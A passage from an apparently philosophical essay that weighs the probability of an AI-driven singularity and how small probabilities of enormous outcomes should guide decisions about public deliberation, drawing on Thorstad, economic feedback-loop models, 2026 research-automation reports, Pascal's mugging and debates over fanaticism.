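How much discussion a singularity deserves depends partly on how likely it is, but premise 1 is only that the probability is not negligible. Most people who insure their houses don't expect a fire, but few would ignore a 1% chance of one. To reject premise 1, a sceptic therefore has to show that a sensible person could ignore the chance of a singularity altogether, even over the centuries that Chalmers allows for it.

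### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

The philosopher David Thorstad has made one of the most detailed cases for doubt. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes advocates' claim that machine intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than human intelligence.

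A singularity requires very fast growth. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold at 2% a year, but only twenty years if it doubled every two years. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses a faster, "hyperbolic" model, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 projection of world population, which was growing so fast that the model predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A period of accelerating growth is therefore weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

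Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. He begins with the burden of proof, arguing that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means that a claim has a low probability before anyone considers the evidence. This argument sets how much advocates have to prove, but it can't persuade someone who starts with a higher probability, so his case depends mostly on the other four reasons.

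One reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companput vastly more people and money into the work, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the slow fish are caught first. The remaining fish are hard for anyone to catch, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty.

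He also argues that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of a procedure instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the procedure runs only ten times faster. Physical limits are another constraint, since faster hardware needs mines, factories and energy, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources that go into it. He cites a review of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which computing power rose exponentially while performance rose linearly at best. But whether performance rises linearly depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a 400-point rating lead means odds of about ten to one at any level of play, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents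 to produce a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and there is now a candidate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. But task length is not the same as general intelligence, and a few years of doubling are open to the objection from population growth.

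Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is more damaging. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis about intelligence and design ability with the example of Alan Turing, arguing that a relatively small difference in ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, because some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer.

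Thorstad thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that the singularity hypothesis is false. His arguments support a weaker claim he also makes, that nobody should place substantial confidence in the hypothesis at this time. Someone could accept that claim and still give a singularity a 2% probability.

### How a feedback loop could outrun diminishing returns

Drew McDermott raised the problem of diminishing returns in his commentary on Chalmers's article. Chalmers answered that his definitions already required every gain in intelligence to exceed some fixed minimum. This answer keeps the argument valid but gives no reason to expect gains of that size.

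Economists have since worked out what would have to be true. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. They then ask how a 1% gain in efficiency affects the rate at which further improvements arrive. It has two effects:

- **Directly**, it changes how hard the next improvement is to find. Call the resulting percentage change in the rate of improvement *s*.
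- **Through AI**, it makes models more capable by *c* per cent, and each 1% of extra capability speeds up the search for improvements by *d* per cent.

Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

*s* + *c* × *d* > 1.

If the sum is below 1, growth slows. Economists have found that *s* is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which is Thorstad's point about ideas. Suppose *s* is 0.4 in AI. With human researchers alone, progress would then fade unless companies kept hiring more of them. But if the route through AI contributed another 0.7, the sum would be 1.1 and progress would speed up, even though each idea was still harder to find than the last. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with an explosion, and measuring them gives only one term of the sum.

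The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because bottlenecks can make *c* or *d* fall as progress continues. AI may be able to write code but lack the judgement to choose a good research question. New ideas also need testing, which takes computing power. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system improves only one of two necessary processes. If both use the same amount of computing power at the start, reducing one's use to zero would only halve the total. The paper calls the result a growth spurt. New algorithms may also bring their full benefit only in larger training runs, so a sudden leap in their quality would achieve little until companies had built more data centres.

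Self-sustaining acceleration is also a smaller event than a singularity, since it could begin and then stop long before AI++. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, which is a stricter definition than Good's. They think acceleration is more likely to come soon in narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, than across the broad range of abilities that matter to the economy. The draft paper *rebooting the singularity*, which replies to recent philosophical critics, defines its subject as a period of rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. Such a period could occur without AI++. A successful defence of this idea would make a singularity more credible but would not show that one is likely. Thorstad himself says that weaker economic claims of this kind deserve serious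 consideration.

### A sceptical paper from 2025 and the evidence of 2026

Sixty years after Good proposed his idea, El Louadi (2025) argues that claims that AI threatens human existence still lack empirical support. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, an unrefereed paper dated 30 November, he writes that nobody has observed any step on the supposed path to catastrophe. According to him, no system has kept improving itself without human help. Experiments designed to achieve this produced small gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and human researchers conceived every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025.

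Some of El Louadi's evidence is weaker than it looks. One graph shows smooth progress since 2012 with no sign of an explosion, but he drew its line by applying a known formula for how performance improves with computing power to the growth in that power. The graph could not have shown a break from the formula, so the absence of one is not evidence. Another graph shows spending on research rising from $52 billion to $250 billion a year while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Gains on a test with a maximum score of 100 will shrink as models approach the top, whether or not research is becoming less productive.

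El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. That argument would be strong if an explosion could have happened at any time since 1965, but Good expected one only after machines could design machines as well as people can. The decades when machines could not do research at all are therefore no evidence either way.

The relevant evidence, on what happens as AI takes over research, has changed since he wrote. In September 2026, 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. The paper cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research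 tasks that would take its staff days.

El Louadi's statement that no model had improved itself in a sustained and autonomous way is still defensible, because people at these companies set the direction and supervise the work. But his view that only human effort advances AI is out of date. The companies' figures warrant caution because both firms were describing their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude, its AI system, had led.

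Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't mean that research goes 26% faster or that an explosion has begun. Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks applies here. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. This limit on speed disappears only when people no longer have to do any of the work, so the last few per cent may matter more than all the progress so far.

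The 22 authors are mainly concerned with that last stage. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Since companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. These systems would help build better successors, which would enlarge the workforce again. The authors think preliminary evidence suggests that this loop could overcome diminishing returns.

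Their argument depends on *r*, the return to research effort. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of research effort brings one and a half doublings of efficiency. When AI does all the research, greater efficiency means more research effort, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. The Chinese journalist 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reports that the authors cite studies of three areas of AI with central estimates of *r* from about 1.2 to 1.9. If research became fully automated and such returns continued, the pace of progress could increase tenfold in about a year and a half, so that what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

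Both conditions are uncertain. Past gains in efficiency came while computing power was also growing quickly, so the same returns may not follow if the number of researchers suddenly rises while the stock of chips stays fixed. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), which relays a report by the American news outlet Axios, the authors themselves say that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Several of them work for AI companies, though InfoCom says they signed in a personal capacity. Their employers have some interest in making the technology sound powerful, but staff also see evidence that outsiders do not.

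### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and used three quantities:

1. The return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1.
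2. The effect of efficiency on capability, which they put at about 6.5 from the relation between computing power and scores on the index.
3. The effect of capability on research effort, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of all three quantities exceeds 1, so the third must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

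For comparison, the authors looked at the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point, compounded. To reach 15% per point, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive. The authors think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI is not now in a self-sustaining acceleration, although they believe the effect of each point is growing.

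The conclusion depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that it triples each year but list other estimates. If it grows only 2.5-fold a year and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises from 15% to about 18%. If it grows tenfold, as one 2026 estimate has it, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% from the staff survey. A return to research of 1.9, the top of the range that the 22 authors cite, would lower the threshold to about 8%. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than the authors assumed, each unit of it may be achieving less, which would raise the threshold.

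The calculation is therefore too rough to show whether the loop is safely below the threshold or close to crossing it. It is evidence against the claim that an explosion has started. It also makes an explosion harder to dismiss, because whether one occurs depends on measurable quantities whose plausible values fall on both sides of the threshold.

### What forecasters were asked

Forecasts are the most common source of numbers in this debate, but most of them are about events other than a singularity. In the surveys that Thorstad cites, AI researchers estimated when human-level AI would arrive. Cunningham and colleagues cite two newer forecasts that are closer to the subject. For one, a pilot study, METR asked experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) about effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency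 of the algorithms. The other is from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the paper's 22 authors.

| Forecaster | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers (2016) | Human-level AI exists | Median respondent: 50% within 40 years, 90% within 100 |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey of top-cited AI researchers (2016) | Human-level AI exists | Median respondent: 50% by 2050, 90% by 2070 |
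| METR's pilot study (August 2025) | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | Median expert: 20%; median superforecaster: 8% |
| Clark (May 2026) | By the end of 2028, an AI system could autonomously build its own successor | 60% |

None of these estimates is the probability of a singularity. The two surveys give dates for the first stage of Chalmers's argument, and Thorstad accepts that stage but rejects the rest. The surveys are also ten years old, and Grace and colleagues found that the answers varied somewhat with the wording of the question. Clark's forecast concerns automation, but even if each system built its own successor, the improvements might shrink with each generation. METR's question bears most directly on the feedback loop because it is about acceleration, but tripling the growth of effective compute for a few years would not necessarily lead to superintelligence.

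The probability of a singularity through AI is the chance of human-level AI multiplied by the chance that an intelligence explosion follows. Someone who is 90% sure of human-level AI this century and gives an explosion a 1% chance after that should put the overall probability at 0.9%. If she gave the explosion a 50% chance, the overall probability would be 45%. Two people can therefore agree about when human-level AI will arrive and still differ fiftyfold on the probability of a singularity. The chance of an explosion also has to allow for Chalmers's defeaters, such as a decision by companies or governments to slow development. Local opposition has already had some effect, since developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

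### Doubt about one's own argument

Suppose that a sceptic finds Thorstad convincing and works out from his reasons that the chance of a singularity is one in a thousand. She should not adopt that figure as her own probability, because the reasoning behind it might be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the point in a formula. If X is the event and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then

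P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

An argument supplies only P(X given A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. She should therefore put the probability at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

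Serious flaws in scientific papers are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large biomedical database would be retracted if every journal in it received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Another study found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results it checked in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. To judge how reliable an argument is, Ord and colleagues suggest assessing its background theory, model and calculations separately.

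Applied to Thorstad's case, the theory is that improving AI resembles other kinds of research, and the model is a particular account of how returns fall and which bottlenecks hold. If our sceptic is 97% sure of the theory, 94% sure of the model given the theory, and 99% sure that she made no slip in her calculations, she should be about 90% sure of the whole argument. If she also thinks that a singularity would have a 20% chance should the argument fail, she gets

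0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0009 + 0.02 = 0.0209,

or about 2.1%. This is roughly twenty times her original estimate, although she still thinks Thorstad is probably right.

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about the argument behind an estimate is more likely to raise than lower an estimate already close to zero, because almost any alternative will be higher. They acknowledge that such doubt also lowers very high estimates. An enthusiast who is 95% sure of a singularity because of Chalmers's argument should also ask how likely that argument is to fail, and what she would believe if it did.

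The obvious objection to the 2.1% is that it depends almost entirely on the 20%. The second term contributes 2 of the 2.09 percentage points, and neither Thorstad's argument nor the formula implies that it should be so large. The total falls to 0.19% if the sceptic gives a singularity only a 1% chance should the argument fail, and rises to 5.09% if the sceptic gives it 50%. Ord and colleagues concede that this conditional probability is generally even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw.

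The objection has some force because refuting Thorstad would not be an argument for a singularity. Even if ideas in AI do not become harder to find, for example, a shortage of chips might still prevent an explosion. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a blog post, complains more generally about people who assign "nontrivial" probabilities to bold claims about the future without offering new evidence for them. Such claims are as endless as Hansson's mere possibilities. One example is the hypothesis that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, which Thorstad says he might well give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Since many bold claims exclude one another, most of them must have very low probabilities.

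One of his targets, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, replied that reasonable people disagree about which claims are initially implausible. He thinks it biases the debate when one side treats its starting point as the default and demands extensive argument from everyone else. Chappell is right that Thorstad's starting point has no special authority, but neither does a starting point of 20%, and it would be a mistake to present the formula's result as a discovery about AI.

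The better defence is that the second term can rest on evidence instead of a bare starting point. Nobody has proposed a mechanism that would lead to compulsory carols, but an intelligence explosion has a proposed mechanism with a known condition for its strength. Estimates of the return to research may satisfy part of that condition, and AI does a growing share of AI research. This evidence would remain if Thorstad's argument failed. It concerns acceleration more than superintelligence, so it doesn't justify exactly 20%, but it does make a figure such as one in a million hard to defend. To keep the total below 0.1% while being 90% sure of the sceptical argument, a person would need to be at least 99% sure that no singularity would come even if that argument failed, although economists cannot yet measure the process well enough to say whether it is speeding up by itself.

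### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, as insurers do with car accidents, on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with the paths of asteroids, or on personal judgement. Human extinction through AI has no comparable record and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. A good record of predicting elections does not show that someone can judge an unprecedented event.

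Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about extinction, but most of what they say applies equally to a singularity. The calculation of 2.1% supports their argument, because changing one guess moved the result from 0.19% to more than 5%. A government that would restrict AI research at a probability of 2.1% but not at 0.2% would be relying on a more precise estimate than anyone can make.

Their objection is less of a problem for premise 1, which needs no exact figure. It also applies to very low estimates. If people cannot reliably judge the chance of a singularity, a sceptic who dismisses the subject by putting the chance at one in a million is relying on the same kind of unreliable estimate. People often take precautions against dangers they have never tried to quantify, so Chappell goes too far in saying that refusing to assign a probability effectively gives the possibility no weight. But declining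 to give a number does not show that the chance is negligible.

Premise 1 is therefore reasonable, mainly because the arguments against a singularity are not strong enough to show that its probability is negligible. There is much less evidence that a singularity is likely. Better measurements could make one seem more or less likely. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could publish without much difficulty, including how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. They found no public data on the share spent on running those AI systems.

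## How small probabilities of very large outcomes should be weighed

A 1% or 2% chance of a singularity is enough for premise 1, but people ignore chances of that size when little depends on them. Most people would go ahead with a picnic despite a 1% chance of rain but would not board a plane that had a 1% chance of crashing. Advocates of deliberation think a singularity is more like the flight, because its effects would be very large and hard to reverse (premise 2). How much discussion this justifies depends on how large the stakes are and how far discussion could change the outcome.

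### The worse the failure, the lower the bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was replying to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI (the risk that it could destroy humanity).

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had damaged the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had foreseen the danger and spent hours the day before arguing for a delay. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said afterwards that it had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked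 NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price thinks a technology that might threaten eight billion people needs a much stricter standard, and he suggests using that of commercial aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day. If there are about three serious accidents a year, that is roughly one for every 10 million flights, which he offers as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. This bound is generous because it ignores how many more lives the technology might threaten. If a serious accident kills 100 people, the expected number of deaths per flight is 1 in 100,000. To keep expected deaths that low with eight billion lives at stake, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 800 trillion, and nobody could show that a new technology was that safe.

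Price also argues that the two sides of the debate carry unequal burdens of proof. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack would be much worse. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious error. With AI, wrongly dismissing a catastrophe would be far worse than wrongly taking it seriously. Price concludes that anyone who dismisses the danger, even an expert in the field, needs a very strong case.

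How unequal the burdens should be depends on what people propose to do about the danger. A doctor needs only a slight suspicion to order a blood test but much more to open someone's chest. Similarly, a low bar is reasonable for discussing a singularity, but a ban on AI research would need stronger evidence.

However, Price's principle relates the probability of a disaster to its size without considering how much an action would reduce the risk. Thiokol's managers could almost certainly have saved the crew by waiting for warmer weather, and the captain of the *Titanic*, whom Price also mentions, could have slowed down. Both had a remedy they knew would work, but nobody knows whether public deliberation would.

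### A rule that includes the difference made

A simple expected-value rule includes all of these quantities. Deliberation is worth its cost if

p × d × V > C,

where p is the probability of a singularity, d is the difference made to the chance of a good outcome, V is the value at stake (how much better a good outcome would be than a bad one) and C is the cost.

The following figures are only an illustration. Suppose that p is 1%, and that a bad outcome would kill all eight billion people now alive while a good one would kill nobody. If each life counts as $1 million, V is $8,000 trillion. Suppose also that a national programme of citizens' assemblies and broadcasts costs $50 million. Since p × V is $80 trillion, the programme breaks even when

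d = $50 million ÷ $80 trillion = 0.000000625,

or about 6 in 10 million. If deliberation raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 50.0001%, it would more than pay for itself. The table shows what happens to the break-even point when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Break-even d |
|---|---|
| No change | 6 in 10 million |
| p is 10% | 6 in 100 million |
| p is 0.1% | 6 in 1 million |
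| The programme costs $500 million | 6 in 1 million |
| A bad outcome kills nobody but makes every life 1% less valuable | 6 in 100,000 |
| The $50 million would otherwise prevent deaths from malaria | 1.7 in 10,000 |

The last row uses a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell, cited in *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020), that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, prevents one child's death for every $3,710 donated. At that price, $50 million would save about 13,500 lives, so deliberation would have to save more than that in expectation, compared with only 50 in the original example. Governments rarely choose between citizens' assemblies and bednets, but money spent on deliberation can't be spent on anything else, so its benefits should be compared with those of the best alternative.

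Because the rule multiplies p by d, a tenfold mistake about either has the same effect on the result. Yet almost all of the effort, including surveys, forecasts and economic models, has gone into estimating p, though d is probably more uncertain. Estimates of p from 0.1% to 50% span a factor of 500, whereas reasonable guesses for d might be 1 in 100, 1 in 100 million, or below zero.

### People alive now and people still to come

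The example counts only people who are alive today. Many writers on existential risk also count everyone who might live later, which makes the stakes far larger. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses figures from this literature. If the Earth stays habitable for about a billion years and a billion people live on it at any one time, there could be ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives. Using that number in the example lowers the break-even d from 6 in 10 million to 1 in 2 trillion.

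Some philosophers object that people who never come into existence lose nothing, so preventing their existence does not harm them. Thorstad argues, without relying on that view, that totals of this size leave out the dangers humanity would still face after surviving this one. If the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, humanity can expect to last about 100 more centuries, not ten million, and the expected number of future lives falls by a factor of 100,000.

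A constant risk has an even more surprising effect on the value of reducing it. Let each century of human life have value v, and let the risk of extinction be r per century. The expected future that an extinction this century would destroy is worth v/r. An effort that removes a fraction f of this century's risk lowers the probability of extinction by f × r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v,

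and r has dropped out. If the risk is high, there is more of it to remove but less of a future to save. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life, which is close to what the case based on people now alive already counts.

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. If humanity gets through a few dangerous centuries, it may be safe for a very long time, and a superintelligence with good values might remove the other dangers. Surviving a singularity would then be worth far more than one century. Thorstad is sceptical of this reply, which adds a prediction about the distant future to an argument that already contains several. He also objects that ten quadrillion is closer to the number of people the planet could hold than to the number likely to be born, because people may choose to have small families.

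Advocates of deliberation can avoid this dispute. Eight billion lives are enough to make the stakes enormous, and nearly everyone agrees that those lives matter. Premise 2 requires only large effects that are hard to reverse, not extinction. Price notes that people cannot learn by trial and error with new kinds of risk, and this matters most when the first error may be permanent.

### When nobody knows whether deliberation would help

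So far the example has assumed that d is positive, but Hansson's test of alternative effects requires an advocate to consider that deliberation might do harm. Suppose she thinks the programme would change the chance of a good outcome by one in a million, but she isn't sure in which direction. The expected benefit is $80 million if it helps, and the expected loss is the same if it backfires. To justify spending $50 million, she would have to be more than 81% confident that it would help.

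If the possible effect is larger, she needs less confidence. With a change of one in a thousand, the expected gain or loss is $80 billion, and she needs only 50.03% confidence that deliberation helps more than it harms. Even a slight reason to think so can then be enough to justify deliberation. But she must have such a reason, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can have one about effects so remote.

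James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are clueless about most of the consequences of their actions. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Nobody could have known this at the time. Any ordinary act may have effects just as large, because it changes who meets whom and which children are later born.

A common answer is that the unknown effects cancel out, since sparing the woman could equally well have prevented a Hitler. Hilary Greaves accepts this answer for simple cases, where every possible bad effect is matched by an equally likely good one. She thinks it fails in complex cases, where there are specific reasons to expect good effects, specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Preventing deaths from malaria, for example, may change the size of a population, which could be good or bad for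 different reasons.

In Balfour's dialogue, a mugger warns a descendant of Blaise Pascal not to drive to one of two shops, because the route passes a diplomatic building and he might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant replies that the other shop is decorated in bright orange, which might provoke some future leader who shops there into a rash decision. The mugger agrees that both stories are possible but says they are not equally probable. For someone who maximises expected value, even the smallest difference in probability is enough to decide where to buy groceries.

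Public deliberation about a singularity is a complex case in Greaves's sense. Citizens might press for better safeguards, or they might push governments into a race, and the two possibilities have different causes. Someone who can say only that the chance of deliberation helping is between 40% and 70% can't use the rule to decide, because the programme passes at one end of the range and fails at the other. Apart from the $50 million saved, the uncertainty doesn't favour silence either, because no one knows the distant effects of leaving the subject to specialists. Progress depends on evidence about effects near enough to observe, such as whether participants in past assemblies became better informed or more frightened.

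### Pascal's mugging

The rule has another weakness when V can grow without limit. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3↑↑3 is already more than seven trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is incomparably larger.

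The stranger is almost certainly lying. But his threat takes only a few words to state, and under some formal theories of reasoning, the probability of a hypothesis depends on how briefly it can be described. The number of victims can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks, so anyone who decides by multiplying the two should pay. Yudkowsky writes that he would sooner question his understanding of rationality than hand over the money, but he worried that an AI built to calculate this way would lack that reluctance.

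*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the arithmetic with a mugger who has forgotten his gun and asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his word. The offer therefore has an expected value of 100 happy days, compared with the one he would lose, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

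Doubting larger promises more defeats the mugger's argument only if credibility falls at least as fast as the reward rises. Pascal expresses this kind of doubt earlier in the story, when he says that a mugger who might bring back 100 livres is much less likely to bring back 20,000. Bostrom's mugger avoids the objection by first asking Pascal how likely it is that the mugger can and will keep any promise, however extravagant, and naming the reward only after Pascal has given a figure.

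### The case for following expected value

Most people conclude that something is wrong with Pascal's reasoning. Wilkinson defends a principle he calls fanaticism, which leads to the same kind of result. Under this principle, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite benefit so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the guaranteed one.

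Wilkinson's own example is a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bednets that are certain to save one life or on research into a strange form of matter called positronium. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making an infinite number of blissful lives possible in the distant future. Expected value favours the research. Wilkinson admits that this conflicts with his intuition, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

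He also argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why the choice is difficult. On your deathbed you receive a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving you ten years. This seems a good trade, so you accept. He keeps offering new trades, and you keep accepting them. Each one multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability to 99.9% of what it was. After 50,000 trades you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die that night.

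Every trade looked better than the one before it, yet the last ticket seems much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to rank such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** it is sometimes better to give up a certain benefit, however good, for a minute chance of an enormous one.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in a benefit can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
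- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

Timidity has strange results, though it may sound like common sense. The simplest way to justify it is to claim that total value has an upper limit. But if enough good things have already happened in remote galaxies, total value may be close to that limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then add almost nothing. Wilkinson similarly objects that people who reject fanaticism have to let events in ancient Egypt affect what they should do today.

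Recklessness also has strange implications. The St Petersburg gamble gives 2 units of value with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A reckless person who had played the gamble would give up any prize they won for the chance to play again. Reckless people also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite benefit, which is the reasoning behind Pascal's original wager on the existence of God.

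Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examined the argument from remote places and times and one of Wilkinson's main arguments. He found neither persuasive, because the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Nick Smith and Bradley Monton propose that people ignore probabilities below some threshold. The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Under this rule, Pascal could refuse to give his wallet to a mugger who promises an enormous but extremely improbable reward. The rule also matches how people behave when they cross a road without thinking about meteorites.

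The simple form of the proposal fails because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely someone describes it. Suppose the devil offers you a 50% chance of ten more happy years. You could spend those years in countless slightly different ways, each of which may be less probable than the threshold. If you ignored them all, you would see no value in the offer. Smith's preferred version avoids this problem in gambles with a finite number of outcomes by setting the threshold below the least likely one. But as Wilkinson points out, this version no longer rules out fanaticism.

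Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, which they call tail discounting. It uses the very best and very worst outcomes, those whose combined probability at each end falls below the threshold, only to break ties. How outcomes are described no longer matters, but the rule gives odd results near the threshold. For example, creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating a single happy life with a probability just above it.

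Whether any of these proposals would count against deliberation depends on which probability we compare with the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, the 1% chance of a singularity (p) in the example is far above it. But the chance that a singularity comes and deliberation makes the difference (p × d) is about 1 in 160 million at the break-even point, far below the threshold.

Tail discounting ignores extreme outcomes if they are improbable enough, regardless of how much an action changes their probability. If the chance of a badly handled singularity is 0.5%, that outcome is too probable to be ignored. Reducing that chance then counts at full value, even if the reduction is only 1 in 160 million, so someone can accept tail discounting and still support the programme.

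Ignoring all tiny changes in probability is a dangerous policy. A government that disregarded every one-in-a-million increase in the chance of a catastrophe could accept a million such increases, each for some minor benefit, and make the catastrophe certain. The policy also gives different answers for a whole and its parts. If 1,000 assemblies together had a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference, the programme would be above the one-in-a-million threshold, but each assembly alone might have a chance of 1 in 100 million and be disregarded. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that discounting small probabilities does not defeat the case for giving great weight to the far future.

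### Does a tiny difference bring the mugger back?

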